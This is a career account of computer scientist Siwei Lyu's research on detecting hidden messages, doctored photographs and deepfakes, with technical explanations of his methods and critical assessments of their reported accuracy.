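# Siwei Lyu: a career in detecting fake images, video and audio

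## Lyu's career in outline and his doctoral research at Dartmouth

Siwei Lyu is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York. He works on media forensics, the study of how to tell whether an image, video or recording is authentic, altered or synthetic, from evidence in the file itself. Since 2002 he has built detectors: programs that take a media file and return a score for how likely it is to be fake. The early ones looked for hidden messages and computer graphics in still pictures. Many of the later ones look for deepfakes, in which a neural network has made a person appear to do or say something they did not. Lyu (2026), in his curriculum vitae, gives these degrees and posts:

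- 1997: BS in information science, Peking University
- 2000: MS in computer science, Peking University
- 2000–2001: assistant researcher, Microsoft Research Asia
- 2005: PhD in computer science, Dartmouth College
- 2005–2008: postdoctoral fellow, New York University
- 2008–2020: assistant, associate and then full professor, University at Albany
- since 2020: professor, University at Buffalo

His home page at the University at Buffalo lists the Microsoft job under 2001 only. According to a short biography from the University Transportation Research Center (UTRC), Lyu helped develop ways to render and recognize digital ink there. Digital ink is the pen strokes that a tablet computer records. The patents that followed cover how to store and display these strokes, and how to separate handwriting from drawings.

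### Forensics without watermarks

Lyu's adviser at Dartmouth was Hany Farid, who had joined the faculty in 1999 after two years in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. (Both testified at the same House hearing in 2019.) Their field, digital forensics, was very new. *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection*, which Farid wrote in the late 2000s, described it as about five years old.

One proposal for restoring trust in photographs was the digital watermark, a mark that the camera or publisher embeds in a file for later checking. Most pictures have no watermark, so Farid's group looked for the traces that tampering leaves by accident. Popescu and Farid (2004), in *Statistical tools for digital forensics*, measured the correlations that particular kinds of tampering introduce into an image. Popescu (2004), in the Dartmouth doctoral thesis *Statistical Tools for Digital Image Forensics*, developed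 separate tests for double JPEG compression, duplicated regions and inconsistent noise, among other things.

Each of those tests looks for one operation. Lyu's thesis, *Natural Image Statistics for Digital Image Forensics* (2005), instead began with a numerical description of ordinary photographs that might reveal many kinds of departure from them. He applied this description to three problems: telling photographs from computer-generated pictures, finding hidden messages, and spotting rebroadcast images (such as a photograph of a print or screen passed off as a photograph of the scene). He then applied the same measurements to authenticating art.

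### The method, step by step

Natural image statistics are numerical regularities that photographs of the real world share and that altered or synthetic images may lack. Farid and Lyu used a counting argument to show why such regularities should exist in *Higher-order Wavelet Statistics and their Application to Digital Forensics* (2003). A grayscale image of N × N pixels with 256 levels of gray can take 256 to the power N² forms, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ for a patch of only 8 × 8 pixels. Nearly all of these would look like static, and photographs make up only a tiny fraction of them.

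To describe that corner, Lyu and Farid needed measurements that record both where in a picture something changes and how fast it changes there. A histogram of pixel brightness is not enough, because a noise pattern can have exactly the same histogram as a photograph. The strengths of the frequencies in the whole image are not enough either, because a cloudy, fractal-like pattern can match them.

They got them by splitting the image into bands. Two filters run along the rows and columns, one keeping slow changes in brightness and the other keeping fast ones. This gives three bands of fine detail, for vertical, horizontal and diagonal features, plus a blurred remainder. The program shrinks the remainder by half and splits it again, which gives three more bands at a coarser scale, and so on. Each number in a band, called a coefficient, is near zero where the picture is smooth and large where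 there is an edge.

For every band, the program then records the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of the coefficients. Kurtosis is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian, or bell curve. For example, if ten coefficients consist of eight zeros, a 4 and a −4, the mean is 0, the variance is 32/10 = 3.2 and the fourth moment is 512/10 = 51.2, so the kurtosis is 51.2/3.2² = 5. These ten numbers are a simplified version of the coefficients from a photograph. Most of a typical scene is smooth, which gives many values near zero, and a few sharp edges give large values of either sign.

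These numbers describe each coefficient separately, but edges extend across neighboring pixels and appear at several scales. So the program also predicts the size of each coefficient from others near it. For a coefficient in the vertical band of the green channel, it uses nine others: the four adjacent coefficients in the same band, the one at the same place in the next coarser band, the diagonal coefficient at that place and its coarser counterpart, and the matching coefficients in the red and blue channels. If v is the column of coefficient sizes and Q is the matrix whose nine columns hold the neighbors' sizes, the least-squares weights are w = (QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀv. The error at each point is log₂ v − log₂ |Qw|. The program fits the weights separately for each image, so the errors measure how well the best linear rule for that image predicts its coefficient sizes. The program also records the mean,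 variance, skewness and kurtosis of these errors.

Four numbers for each of three orientations at each of three scales give 36 statistics of the coefficients and 36 of the errors in each color channel, or 216 for a color image. The last step is to train a classifier on these lists of 216 numbers from labeled training images. Lyu and Farid used a linear classifier, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary, and a support vector machine, which can use a curved one. Farid had first used only a linear classifier, to detect hidden messages in grayscale images. Lyu's first paper, *Detecting Hidden Messages Using Higher-Order Statistics and Support Vector Machines*, written with Farid in 2002, switched to the support vector machine.

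### Photographs against computer graphics

The first application had a legal motive. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a 1996 law that banned computer-generated as well as real child pornography. In *How Realistic is Photorealistic?*, Lyu and Farid (2005) pointed out that a defendant could now always claim that an image was computer-generated, and that prosecutors needed a way to answer that claim.

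They collected 40,000 photographs from one website and 6,000 computer-generated pictures from two others, and measured the central 256 × 256 pixels of each. They trained the classifiers on 32,000 photographs and 4,800 computer-generated pictures, and tested them on the rest. Averaged over 100 random splits, the support vector machine caught about 67% of the computer-generated pictures while misclassifying about 1% of the photographs. The linear classifier caught about 55%. The 1% figure is the false positive rate, the share of authentic files that a detector wrongly calls fake. It needs to be low here because a false positive would support a guilty defendant's false claim that a real photograph was computer-generated, which the method was meant to refute.

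Photographs of trees and plants were especially easy to classify, as were computer-generated pictures with a plastic look or no depth of field. The photographs the classifier got wrong included several of road signs and one of a painting.

It is doubtful how far the 1% false positive rate holds for other photographs. Lyu and Farid also tried 14 pictures from a different website, fakeorfoto.com, seven of each kind, and the classifier got five of seven right in both groups. The five computer-generated pictures it identified are consistent with the main result, as Lyu and Farid said, but if the true false positive rate were 1%, two or more errors in seven photographs would occur only about once in 500 tries. The site may have picked photographs that look artificial. But the training photographs were also unusual. Their 2006 paper, which drew on the same source, describes its pictures as digital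 scans of film, and a classifier trained on such a collection could learn features of film and scanners that other photographs don't share.

As a check, Lyu and Farid gave the training images random labels and trained ten new classifiers. The best had a detection rate of 27.6%, compared with 66.8% with the true labels. They concluded that the method picks up fundamental differences between photographs and graphics. The drop does show that the classifier wasn't simply flexible enough to fit any labels. But random labels also break the link between a picture's label and the website it came from, so the check cannot show whether the classifier learned differences between photographs and graphics or between collections.

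Lyu and Farid were fairly hopeful that their method would be hard to evade deliberately. The 216 statistics are easy enough to compute, but it is much less obvious how to alter a rendered picture so that all of them resemble a photograph's. They expected someone to manage it eventually, and expected better detectors to follow.

### Hidden messages

Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking file, for instance by changing the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness so that those digits spell out a text, a change the eye can't see. In *Steganalysis Using Higher-Order Image Statistics*, Lyu and Farid (2006) asked whether the statistics of an image would reveal that it held a message, whichever program had hidden it.

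They took 40,000 photographs and made 40,000 copies with messages inside, using five hiding programs for JPEG files and four message sizes. The largest messages filled the whole capacity of the picture and the smallest about 5% of it. Training used 32,000 clean images and 32,000 with messages, and testing used the remaining 8,000 of each. To the 216 statistics they added another 216 that describe phase, roughly how edges and other local structures line up. The share of messages each classifier found, averaged over the five programs, was as follows:

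| Classifier | False positive rate | Message at 100% of capacity | 78% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 1% | 44.7% | 26.7% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| Support vector machine | about 1% | 78.2% | 64.5% | 37.0% | 7.8% |
| Support vector machine, stricter | 0.1% | 70.7% | 56.5% | 27.7% | 3.9% |
| One-class, trained on clean images only | about 1% | 76.9% | 61.5% | 30.3% | 5.4% |

When messages filled only 5% of capacity, the linear classifier did no better than chance. The support vector machine did only somewhat better, and Lyu and Farid conceded that messages this small would probably go undetected. They expected hiding programs to adapt by using less and less of each picture, so small messages would still pass but large ones would become harder to hide.

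The stricter setting misses somewhat more hidden messages, but it raises far fewer false alarms, which matters when such messages are rare. Suppose one picture in a thousand on a website carries a full-capacity message. At a false positive rate of 1%, scanning a thousand pictures would produce about ten false alarms and, on average, less than one real detection. At 0.1%, it would produce about one false alarm.

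The one-class result is, to my mind's eye of the forensic problem, the most useful line in the table.

That classifier is trained only on clean images. It learns a boundary around them and flags any image that falls outside, so it doesn't need examples from every message-hiding program in circulation. It still did almost as well as the version trained on both clean images and images with hidden messages. The phase statistics added little. When Lyu and Farid added statistics to a linear classifier one at a time, in order of usefulness, the first 70 all came from the original 216.

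The method performed poorly when pictures had a different JPEG quality setting from those used in training, a difference most people would never notice. These settings trade detail for file size. A classifier trained on pictures at quality 90 wrongly flagged 1.2% of clean pictures at that quality and 22.6% at quality 70. When a classifier trained at quality 70 was tested at quality 90, average detection fell from 54.4% to 19.2% and false positives rose from 1.2% to 8.7%. Lyu and Farid called the classifiers "largely useless" at qualities other than the one used in training. They proposed a separate classifier for each setting, which is workable because a JPEG file reveals how strongly it was compressed.

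They also compared their results with those of Jessica Fridrich, whose detector used only 23 statistics and a linear classifier. With false positives at 1%, their detector found more of the messages hidden with the program F5 than hers did, though never more than 26.3%. With another program, OutGuess, theirs found 53.8% of shorter messages to her 31.1%, but only 71.3% of longer ones to her 99.1%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different images, but it gives little reason to think that 432 statistics were always better than 23 well-chosen ones.

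The paper won a Best Paper Award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society, an engineers' association. Lyu dates the award 2010 in his curriculum vitae and May 2011 on his home page. Both dates make sense because the society presents each year's awards at its next annual conference. The society's *Best Paper Award* list includes the paper among six for 2010, and Treichler (2011), in *2010 IEEE Signal Processing Society Awards Announced*, gave Prague, in 2011, as the place for presenting that year's awards.

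### Drawings and paintings

The art project predates both of these papers and used far less data. *A digital technique for art authentication* (Lyu, Rockmore and Farid, 2004) studied 13 landscape drawings that experts had at some time attributed to Pieter Bruegel the Elder, the sixteenth-century Flemish artist. Experts now accept eight as his and regard five as imitations. The researchers hoped the band statistics would capture an artist's pen strokes much as they capture the texture of a photograph.

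The team scanned slides of the drawings, converted them to grayscale so that color would not affect the comparison, and cut each into 64 patches. They computed 72 statistics for each patch, so each drawing became a set of 64 points in 72-dimensional space. They compared two drawings using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. They then placed all 13 drawings on a three-dimensional map that preserved the distances between them as closely as possible.

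On that map they drew a sphere around the eight accepted drawings, centered on their average position. The eight lie between 0.17 and 0.90 from the center, and the five imitations between 1.33 and 2.20. One accepted drawing and one imitation both show a mule caravan on a hillside, which makes it less likely that the method was just sorting the drawings by subject.

The eight fall inside the sphere because the team drew it to contain them, knowing which they were. The five imitations fall outside, with a clear gap, which shows that the statistics differ between these two groups of drawings. The team did not hold back any accepted drawings to test the sphere on, so the result gives no error rate for a new drawing of unknown authorship. The 13 drawings also cannot show whether the difference comes from the artist's hand or from something that happens to go with it, such as the paper, the ink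 or the condition of the sheet. Lyu and his colleagues called the results preliminary.

They also examined a *Madonna with Child* by the Renaissance painter Perugino, whose apprentices probably painted part of it. Of the six faces, the three on the left were similar, with an average distance of 0.61 between them, while the average for the others was 1.79. The team took this as a sign of at least four painters, which agreed with the opinion of some art historians. The result can be checked only against that opinion, since no one knows for certain who painted each face. The faces also differ in size, with the largest giving 189 patches and the smallest 54.

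Rockmore later returned to Bruegel's drawings with two other Dartmouth researchers, James Hughes and Daniel Graham, using a new method that drew on brain science, according to *Researchers develop new method of quantitative art authentication* (2010). By then, Lyu had held a postdoctoral post in New York and moved to Albany, where he worked on doctored photographs.

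## Postdoctoral research and the detection of doctored photographs at Albany

From 2005 to 2008 Lyu was a postdoctoral fellow at New York University's Center for Neural Science, where he and Eero Simoncelli studied the statistics of photographs with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The work had no forensic purpose, but it examined a regularity that the method in Lyu's thesis had already used: a filter that responds strongly at one place in a photograph tends to respond strongly nearby too.

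### Why neighboring filter responses stay dependent

Two quantities are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Images would be easier to store and analyze if they were described by independent numbers. The usual way to look for such a description is linear, replacing the original numbers with weighted sums of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks uncorrelated sums. Independent component analysis (ICA) then looks for sums that are as close to independent as possible.

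In *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, Lyu and Simoncelli (2009) showed why neither PCA nor ICA does much to make neighboring filter responses independent. Each pair of responses from a filter at two nearby places can be plotted as a point. Once PCA has removed the correlation and rescaled the axes, the cloud of points is nearly round, so the rotation that ICA can still apply changes little.

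But the two responses are still dependent. Most points come from smooth parts of the picture and sit close to the center, while a few lie far out in every direction. If one response is very large, the pair is probably one of those few, so the other is more likely to be large as well. In a round cloud of points, the two coordinates are independent only if the cloud is Gaussian.

Radial Gaussianization therefore turns the cloud of points into a Gaussian by changing each point's distance r from the center to g(r) = G⁻¹(F(r)), while keeping its direction. F(r) is the share of points within distance r, and G is the same function for a Gaussian. For pairs of values, G(r) = 1 − exp(−r²/2). A point farther out than half of the others moves to distance 1.18, and one farther out than 99% of them moves to 3.03, whatever their original distances.

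Lyu and Simoncelli measured dependence in bits, with zero meaning independence, and averaged the results over ten photographs. For close neighbors, PCA removed about 20% of the dependence and ICA removed no more. Radial Gaussianization removed nearly 100% for pairs fewer than 16 pixels apart. Beyond that distance the cloud stops being round, and the method can make the responses more dependent. Its advantage also shrank as the blocks grew from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels, so it describes small neighborhoods well but not whole pictures.

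They also compared radial Gaussianization with divisive normalization, a model of visual neurons that scales down each response according to the strength of nearby ones. On 5 × 5 blocks from one photograph, divisive normalization removed 0.17 bits of dependence per coefficient and radial Gaussianization removed 0.26. The similarity between the two methods fits the idea that early vision reduces redundancy, but a comparison on one image is weak evidence for it.

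### The Albany lab and the CAREER award

Lyu had moved to the University at Albany by the time he and Simoncelli presented a first version of this work, *Reducing statistical dependencies in natural signals using radial Gaussianization*, at a conference in December 2008. He was the founding director of Albany's Computer Vision and Machine Learning Lab, according to his University at Buffalo home page.

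In 2010 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Lyu a CAREER award, its grant for promising early-career faculty, worth $500,000 over five years. The project description, University at Buffalo's *CAREER*, centers on a new image representation "based on a simple nonlinear transform", which continues his work with Simoncelli. The announcement from the University at Albany (2010) instead emphasized detecting altered pictures. It included a well-known hoax that combined a photograph of an Air Force helicopter over San Francisco Bay with one of a leaping great white shark. The grant supported both forensic methods described below.

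### Finding a patch copied within one picture

A forger can hide an object by covering it with background from elsewhere in the same photograph, or turn one object into several by copying it. Researchers call this region duplication. Earlier detectors, including one by Popescu and Farid, searched for matching blocks of pixels. They worked on unaltered copies but not on copies that the forger had rotated or resized.

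Lyu and Xunyu Pan, a doctoral student at Albany, matched distinctive points instead in *Region Duplication Detection Using Image Feature Matching* (Pan and Lyu, 2010). Their program finds these keypoints with a standard algorithm called SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which describes the surroundings of each with 128 numbers. The numbers represent how brightness changes around the point, relative to the point's own scale and main direction, so they stay about the same if someone turns, resizes or darkens the patch. The program pairs each keypoint with the most similar one outside its immediate neighborhood, and keeps the pair only if no other candidate is nearly as similar.

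The program next works out how the forger moved the patch. Pan and Lyu allowed any combination of shifting, rotating, stretching and shearing. Six numbers describe such a transformation and each pair of keypoints gives two equations, so three pairs are enough, provided the points do not lie on a line. Since many pairs are false matches, the program repeatedly picks a few at random, computes the transformation from them and counts how many other pairs fit it. It keeps the transformation that fits the most pairs.

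Finally, the method compares the 5 × 5 pixels around every point with those around its transformed position. It marks areas with a high correlation as the suspected original and copy. Mirrored copies need a separate search against a flipped version of the picture, because SIFT's descriptions change under reflection.

To test the program, Pan and Lyu made 1,500 forgeries from 25 photographs by copying square patches 32, 64 or 96 pixels wide. They left some copies unchanged and rotated, resized, sheared or darkened the others. The program detected every forgery with a 64- or 96-pixel patch, but did much worse with 32-pixel patches, which contain fewer keypoints. It wrongly flagged three of 325 untouched photographs. Two earlier detectors did about as well on unchanged copies but found almost none of the altered ones.

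The perfect score on larger patches came from tests in which Pan and Lyu copied only squares containing more than 50 keypoints. The method's main weakness is areas with few keypoints. If a forger hides something under a patch of clear sky or blank wall, the program may find nothing to match, and Pan and Lyu showed an obvious forgery of this sort that it missed. The program also wrongly flagged three untouched pictures because parts of them were nearly identical.

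They also ran it on a news photograph that had appeared on the front pages of the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* before doubts arose about the image. The method marked the same two regions that photography experts believed to be copies.

### Finding a patch from another picture by its noise

Splicing means pasting part of one photograph into another, as in the helicopter and shark hoax. Matching keypoints doesn't detect it, because the pasted part has no duplicate in the picture. But the pasted part may differ from the rest of the picture in its noise, the fine random variation that comes from the camera's sensor and from later processing. In *Exposing Image Splicing with Inconsistent Local Noise Variances* (2012), Pan, Zhang and Lyu estimated the noise around every pixel and looked for regions where it differed. They extended the method and tested it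 further in *Exposing Region Splicing Forgeries with Blind Local Noise Estimation* (Lyu, Pan and Zhang, 2013).

Noise is hard to separate from detail in the scene. The method does this using excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for filtered photographs. Adding Gaussian noise lowers it by an amount that depends on how much noise there is.

Suppose a filter splits off one band of a noisy picture. Let v be the variance of that band, n the variance of the noise, k the excess kurtosis the band would have without noise, and k′ the excess kurtosis it actually has. If the noise is independent of the picture, variances add, so the clean band has variance v − n. Excess kurtosis times squared variance gives a quantity called the fourth cumulant, which also adds for independent signals and is zero for Gaussian noise. The noise therefore leaves it unchanged:

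k′v² = k(v − n)²

Dividing by v² and taking the square root gives

√k′ = √k × (1 − n/v)

The program can measure k′ and v, but one equation is not enough to find both k and n. A second band would help only if it did not add another unknown k, so Lyu and his colleagues treated the clean value k as the same in every band.

For example, if two bands have variances of 5 and 2 and square-root kurtosis values of 1.6 and 1.0, the equations are 1.6 = √k(1 − n/5) and 1.0 = √k(1 − n/2), where n is the noise variance and k is the kurtosis without noise. The solution is n = 1 and √k = 2, since 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Noise makes up half of the second band's variance and reduces its square-root kurtosis by half, from 2 to 1.

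In real pictures, no single pair of values fits every band exactly, so the program uses 63 bands and finds the best fit. This is the same as plotting √k′ against 1/v and drawing a straight line by least squares. The line meets the vertical axis at √k, and its downward slope divided by √k is n. A formula gives the answer directly, so the program can compute it in a small window around every pixel. Running totals of the pixel values, which make the sum over any rectangle quick to look up, cut the time for a 600 × 800 picture from more than 600 seconds to 8.

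The assumption of a constant k has some support. Lyu and colleagues modeled a small piece of a photograph as a Gaussian pattern multiplied by a random strength, low in smooth areas and high in busy ones. In that model the excess kurtosis depends only on how much the strength varies, so every filter gives the same value. The model is closely related to the round clouds that Lyu had studied with Simoncelli. In 200 real photographs, most filters gave values near a constant, with some outliers. Randomly generated filters gave more uniform values than standard ones.

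The estimates were accurate when the noise was Gaussian. Lyu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.81 gray levels, on a scale of 255, to 25 photographs, and their average estimate was equivalent to 0.84. An earlier kurtosis method by Daniel Zoran and Yair Weiss, which also assumed a constant k but had no closed formula, gave the equivalent of 1.33.

### How well the noise method found forgeries

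The program finds splices by grouping pixels with similar noise estimates into regions and discarding the small isolated ones. The researchers ran it on 180 spliced pictures from a Columbia University collection and on entries to an online photo-manipulation contest, including one that put a hippopotamus in the Arctic. Both papers show examples in which the program outlined the pasted object well. It wrongly reported splices in five of the 180 untouched Columbia pictures, a false positive rate of 2.8%.

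Neither paper reports what share of the 180 forgeries the program caught, so there is no detection rate to compare with the false positive rate. In University at Albany's *Scientists Develop Method for Authenticating Digital Images by Analyzing 'Noise'* (2012), Lyu credited the method with high detection accuracy. The conference paper makes the narrower claim that the method is accurate "at the level of pixels", which concerns how finely it can outline a region, not how often it finds one.

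The papers measure accuracy on artificial forgeries. For the journal version, Lyu and colleagues cut rectangles from photographs, added Gaussian noise to them and pasted them into other photographs. The program did better with larger rectangles and stronger noise, and worse after heavy JPEG compression. These tests favor the method because the forgeries contain the kind of noise the formula assumes, whereas real sensor noise also depends on the brightness of each part of the scene.

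The method cannot detect a forgery if both photographs are about equally noisy, as two shots from the same camera at the same settings might be. Heavy compression also makes detection harder because it removes much of the fine detail in which noise shows up. On two heavily compressed forgeries, the program found only part of the altered area, while a rival method that looks for traces of double JPEG compression did better. However, the rival method works only on JPEG files, and only if the background was previously saved at a different quality setting from the composite.

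Texture causes false alarms because leaves against a plain sky, for example, can look like a noisy region beside a quiet one, even though both belong to the same photograph. Large overexposed areas also disrupt the noise estimates. Lyu and colleagues pointed out that a forger could use the researchers' program to measure the noise in both pictures and even out the difference before saving the result. They recommended combining their method with detectors that rely on other evidence. In the 2012 announcement, Lyu set a modest aim for the field, which was to limit undetectable changes or make a believable forgery require more time and skill.

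### Later work at Albany, to 2017

Pan, Zhang and Lyu applied the same approach to sound in *Detecting Splicing in Digital Audios Using Local Noise Level Estimation*. They searched recordings for sudden changes in noise level, using the fact that the kurtosis of filtered audio is also nearly constant across bands. In 2013 the NSF awarded Lyu another $400,000 to study noise in images and audio (University at Albany, *UAlbany Computer Scientist Receives Prestigious NSF Award to Detect Noise*, 2013).

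Albany promoted Lyu to associate professor in 2014. Forensics was only part of his research by then. His curriculum vitae also lists many papers on tracking people and objects in video, and others on the theory of training classifiers.

In 2016 he became principal investigator on a $448,000 grant from the Media Forensics program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The project, "Photons, pixels, photoshop and the Internet", was to examine the integrity of visual media throughout their life cycle. It ran until 2020, by which time he was working mainly on deepfakes.

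## Deepfake detection at Albany and testimony in 2019

The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit account that began posting face-swapped pornography in late 2017. It now covers still images and sound recordings as well as video. Lyu's group at Albany began working on deepfake detection in 2018 and released papers on three detectors between June and November. Each detector relied on a different flaw in the face-swap programs of the time.

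### How the face swaps worked

Suppose a forger has a video of Alice and wants it to show Bob. In every frame, the program finds Alice's face and its landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. It turns and scales the face until the landmarks fit a standard layout, crops it to a small square, often 64 × 64 pixels, and passes the square to an autoencoder.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. The forger trains one encoder on both faces but a separate decoder for each person. The encoder therefore tends to record what the two faces can share, such as an expression, while each decoder supplies one person's features. If the program encodes Alice's face and rebuilds it with Bob's decoder, the result is Bob's face with Alice's expression.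 The program then warps this face back to its place in the frame, trims it with a mask and smooths the edges.

### Missing blinks

Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) proposed in *In Ictu Oculi* (Latin for "in the blink of an eye") that a face that never blinks is probably synthetic. A resting adult blinks about 17 times a minute. A decoder can produce only the kinds of faces it was trained on, and forgers collected their training photographs from the internet, where people seldom post pictures of themselves with their eyes shut.

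Their program crops the eyes from each frame and passes them to a neural network that picks out visual features. A second network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, estimates whether the eye is open or closed. The memory helps when a frame is ambiguous, because an eye that was wide open a thirtieth of a second ago is unlikely to be shut now. The team trained the networks on a public collection of about 2,400 eye images and 40 videos of real people, and tested them on ten more videos.

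The program scored 99% on AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen closed eye as more likely to be closed than a randomly chosen open one. Guessing would score 50%. A network without memory scored 98%, and a simple formula based on the shape of the eyelids scored 79%.

These scores are for telling open eyes from closed ones in real videos. The team also made 49 fake videos, but the paper gives no detection rate for them. Its main illustration shows a real clip in which the person blinks within six seconds, beside a fake with no blink in that time. Six seconds is short for such a test because people blink much less often while reading, perhaps 4.5 times a minute, and the paper notes that politicians on camera are probably reading. In a 2018 article for *The Conversation*, Lyu put the detection rate at over 95%, but did not make clear whether he meant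 detecting blinks or detecting fakes.

The University at Albany (2018) announced the method on June 20. A few weeks after the draft paper went online, the team received anonymous emails with links to fake YouTube videos in which people blinked more normally, according to Schneier on Security's *Detecting Fake Videos* (2018). Lyu had expected this. The paper warned that skilled forgers could add realistic blinking, and his article explained that they could do so by including closed-eye pictures in the training set or by training on video. He compared the contest between forgers and detectors to a game of chess. By 2023 he was citing bad blinking as a problem that generators had since fixed, according to University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (2023).

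### Mismatched head poses

A face swap replaces the middle of the face and leaves the jaw and outer cheeks unchanged. The new features rarely sit exactly where the old ones were. In *Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses* (2018), Yang, Li and Lyu compared 795 pairs of 64 × 64 images and found that a landmark moved by 1.5 pixels on average. A viewer might not notice the shift, but it could change the direction the head appears to point.

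Their method estimates that direction twice, once from landmarks across the whole face and once from only the central ones. Each time, it searches for the rotation R and the shift t that bring the landmarks on a three-dimensional model of an average face, as a camera would see them, closest to those in the picture. If the two directions are the unit vectors a and c, the mismatch is 1 − a·c, which is zero when they agree. For real faces, the mismatch was mostly below 0.02, an angle of about 11 degrees. For most fakes, it was between 0.02 and 0.08, or up to about 23 degrees.

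The final classifier was a support vector machine like the one in Lyu's thesis work. It took 12 numbers as input, the differences between the two rotations and between the two shifts. Yang and colleagues trained it on frames from 35 real and 35 fake videos and tested it on 14 of each. All the videos came from the UADFV collection, which consists of the 49 fakes from the blink project and the 49 real videos used to make them. The AUC for separating fakes from real images was 89.0% for single frames and 97.4% for whole videos. On 493 images from a DARPA challenge, it was 84.3%.

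Those scores turned out to mean very little. Lutz and Bassett (2021), in *DeepFake Detection with Inconsistent Head Poses*, reproduced the high score on UADFV and traced it to the fakes, all of which have the face of the actor Nicolas Cage. When they gave the Albany group's trained model 56 genuine pictures of Cage and 55 of other celebrities, it reliably classified the pictures of Cage as fake.

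They also found a fault in the geometry. The landmarks lie almost in a plane, so a head seen from the front and one seen through the back of the skull can fit the same points nearly equally well. At least one of the two estimates had the head the wrong way round in 96% of the training frames. In a third of them exactly one did, which produced a large mismatch that was unrelated to face swapping but happened to be more common among the fakes. Correcting this lowered the AUC on UADFV from about 98% to 88%. On four newer collections the original model scored between 46% and 54%, about the same as guessing, and retraining helped little.

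Lyu and Farid's 2005 classifier may also have learned differences between collections, but the problem was more severe here because all the fakes showed the same face.

### Warping artifacts

The most successful of the three detectors relied on how face-swap programs resize faces. These programs produce faces of one fixed size and then stretch or shrink them to fit the frame, so the swapped face may be blurrier than the hair and neck around it. In *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts*, Li and Lyu (2018) trained neural networks to recognize this difference in sharpness.

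They did so without using any deepfakes. Their program started with 24,442 ordinary photographs of faces. It aligned a face to a randomly chosen size, blurred it slightly and warped it back into the photograph. It also varied the colors and the outline of the blurred area to keep the network from learning one particular look. These operations take moments, whereas training a face-swap model to make examples would have taken about 72 hours on a graphics card. The approach also avoided the Cage problem, because each altered training image kept its own subject's face. Lyu and Farid had sought a similar advantage with their one-class detector for hidden messages, which learned only from clean pictures.

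The best network, a standard design called ResNet-50, reached an AUC of 97.4% on single frames from UADFV. On DeepfakeTIMIT, a collection with 32 subjects, it scored 99.9% when the synthetic faces were 64 pixels wide and 93.2% when they were 128. One would expect this drop if the network was responding to resolution. The drop also suggested that a forger might beat the detector by generating larger faces.

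AUC makes all these detectors look closer to practical use than they were. It averages over every possible threshold, so a high AUC does not show how many fakes a detector would catch at a low false positive rate, such as the 1% at which Lyu and Farid had reported results in their early work.

### Celeb-DF and the drop in scores

By 2019 several detectors had nearly perfect scores on the available benchmarks, which are fixed collections of real and fake files that researchers use to compare detectors. The fakes in these collections were often crude, with visible seams, mismatched skin or two sets of eyebrows. Lyu's group and researchers at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences built *Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) as a harder benchmark and presented it at a leading computer vision conference in 2020.

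Celeb-DF has 590 real videos, taken from YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities, and 5,639 fakes made by swapping faces between them. The clips average 13 seconds, and the fakes contain more than two million frames. The team improved the standard face-swap program in four ways:

- Larger networks produced faces of 256 × 256 pixels.
- Random color changes during training, followed by a color-matching step, brought the new face closer to the skin around it.
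- A wider synthetic face and a better mask covered the original eyebrows and hid the seam.
- Smoothing the landmark positions over time reduced flicker.

The researchers then ran existing detectors, without retraining them, on Celeb-DF and older collections. The table gives the AUC for single frames, in percent. FaceForensics++ is an academic collection, and Xception is a general-purpose network that other researchers had trained on it. The Facebook column covers an early release of videos for that company's detection contest.

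| Detector | UADFV | FaceForensics++ | Facebook | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose | 89.0 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
| Warping | 97.4 | 80.1 | 72.7 | 56.9 |
| Warping, improved version | 97.7 | 93.0 | 75.5 | 64.6 |
| Xception, trained on moderately compressed video | 91.2 | 99.7 | 72.2 | 65.3 |
| Xception, trained on heavily compressed video | 83.6 | 95.5 | 69.7 | 65.5 |

No detector in the study scored higher on Celeb-DF than the 65.5% in the last row. The study did not include the blink detector. Heavy compression, which is common when people repost videos, reduced the improved warping detector's score from 64.6% to 47.2%.

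Part of the drop in scores came from how Celeb-DF was made. The Albany group knew which traces its own detectors used, and the dataset's larger faces remove much of the difference in resolution that the warping method needs. Celeb-DF is therefore a fair imitation of what a forger who had read the research could produce, but the scores don't show how common such forgers were. Xception's results on FaceForensics++ were near-perfect because it had trained on the same collection.

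Celeb-DF was still difficult for detectors in 2022, when the survey *Deepfake Detection* called it one of the most challenging public collections and noted that most existing models had failed on its 518 official test videos. But all its fakes come from one face-swap method, so a detector could learn that method and still fail on others. Li, Lyu and two colleagues made this criticism themselves in *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a successor with 22 methods that also covers fakes in which a real person's face takes on someone else's expressions or speech.

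Lyu was also an academic adviser to the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook organized with Microsoft and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group. Entrants trained detectors on videos that Facebook supplied, and the organizers ranked them on a hidden set. When Facebook announced the results in June 2020, the best accuracy on the public test set was about 83%, but the winner classified only about 65% of the hidden videos correctly. This figure measures accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with the Celeb-DF scores, which measure AUC. In both cases, though, detectors did much worse on fakes unlike those they had trained on.

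### The House hearing

On September 26, 2019, Lyu testified before the Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight of the House science committee. The other witnesses were his former adviser Farid, by then at Berkeley, and Camille François of Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns.

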